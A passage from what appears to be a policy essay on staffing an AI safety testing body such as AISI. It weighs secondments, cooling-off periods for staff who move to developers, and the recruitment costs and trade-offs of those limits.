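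Fixed-term secondments would let a testing body borrow people it could not afford to hire. The effect on independence depends on who normally employs them. Academics on a two-year secondment have a university post to return to, so they have less reason to please a developer, and the testing body knows in advance when it will need a replacement. An engineer on secondment from a developer may know more about the newest models, but has a reason to protect that company and will return to it knowing how the tests work. Such an engineer could help build tools like Inspect without seeing any held-back tests or competitors' models. Stein and colleagues similarly suggest that a public body keep a list of accredited outside experts and call on them when many new models arrive at once.

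The main objection to strict limits is that skilled people will refuse the job. Charnock and colleagues accept that cooling-off periods could make recruitment harder, and think that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical because so few people have the skills. A testing body that gained independence by hiring weaker testers would miss more dangers and be a weaker check on developers.

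The reply is that the limits can be narrow, and that recruits would know the terms before accepting a job. The limits need not apply to an engineer who has worked only on open-source software. The government could pay a full salary during the wait to those who have seen held-back tests or judged a developer's safeguards. If ten such people left AISI for developers each year, paying them all for a year at the top rate would cost £1.45 million, about 2% of AISI's budget.

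Pay does not make up for a year of missed experience, so some people would still refuse, though nobody appears to have measured how many. AISI could find out fairly cheaply by offering some new recruits a higher salary if they agree to wait six months before joining a developer, and counting how many accept.
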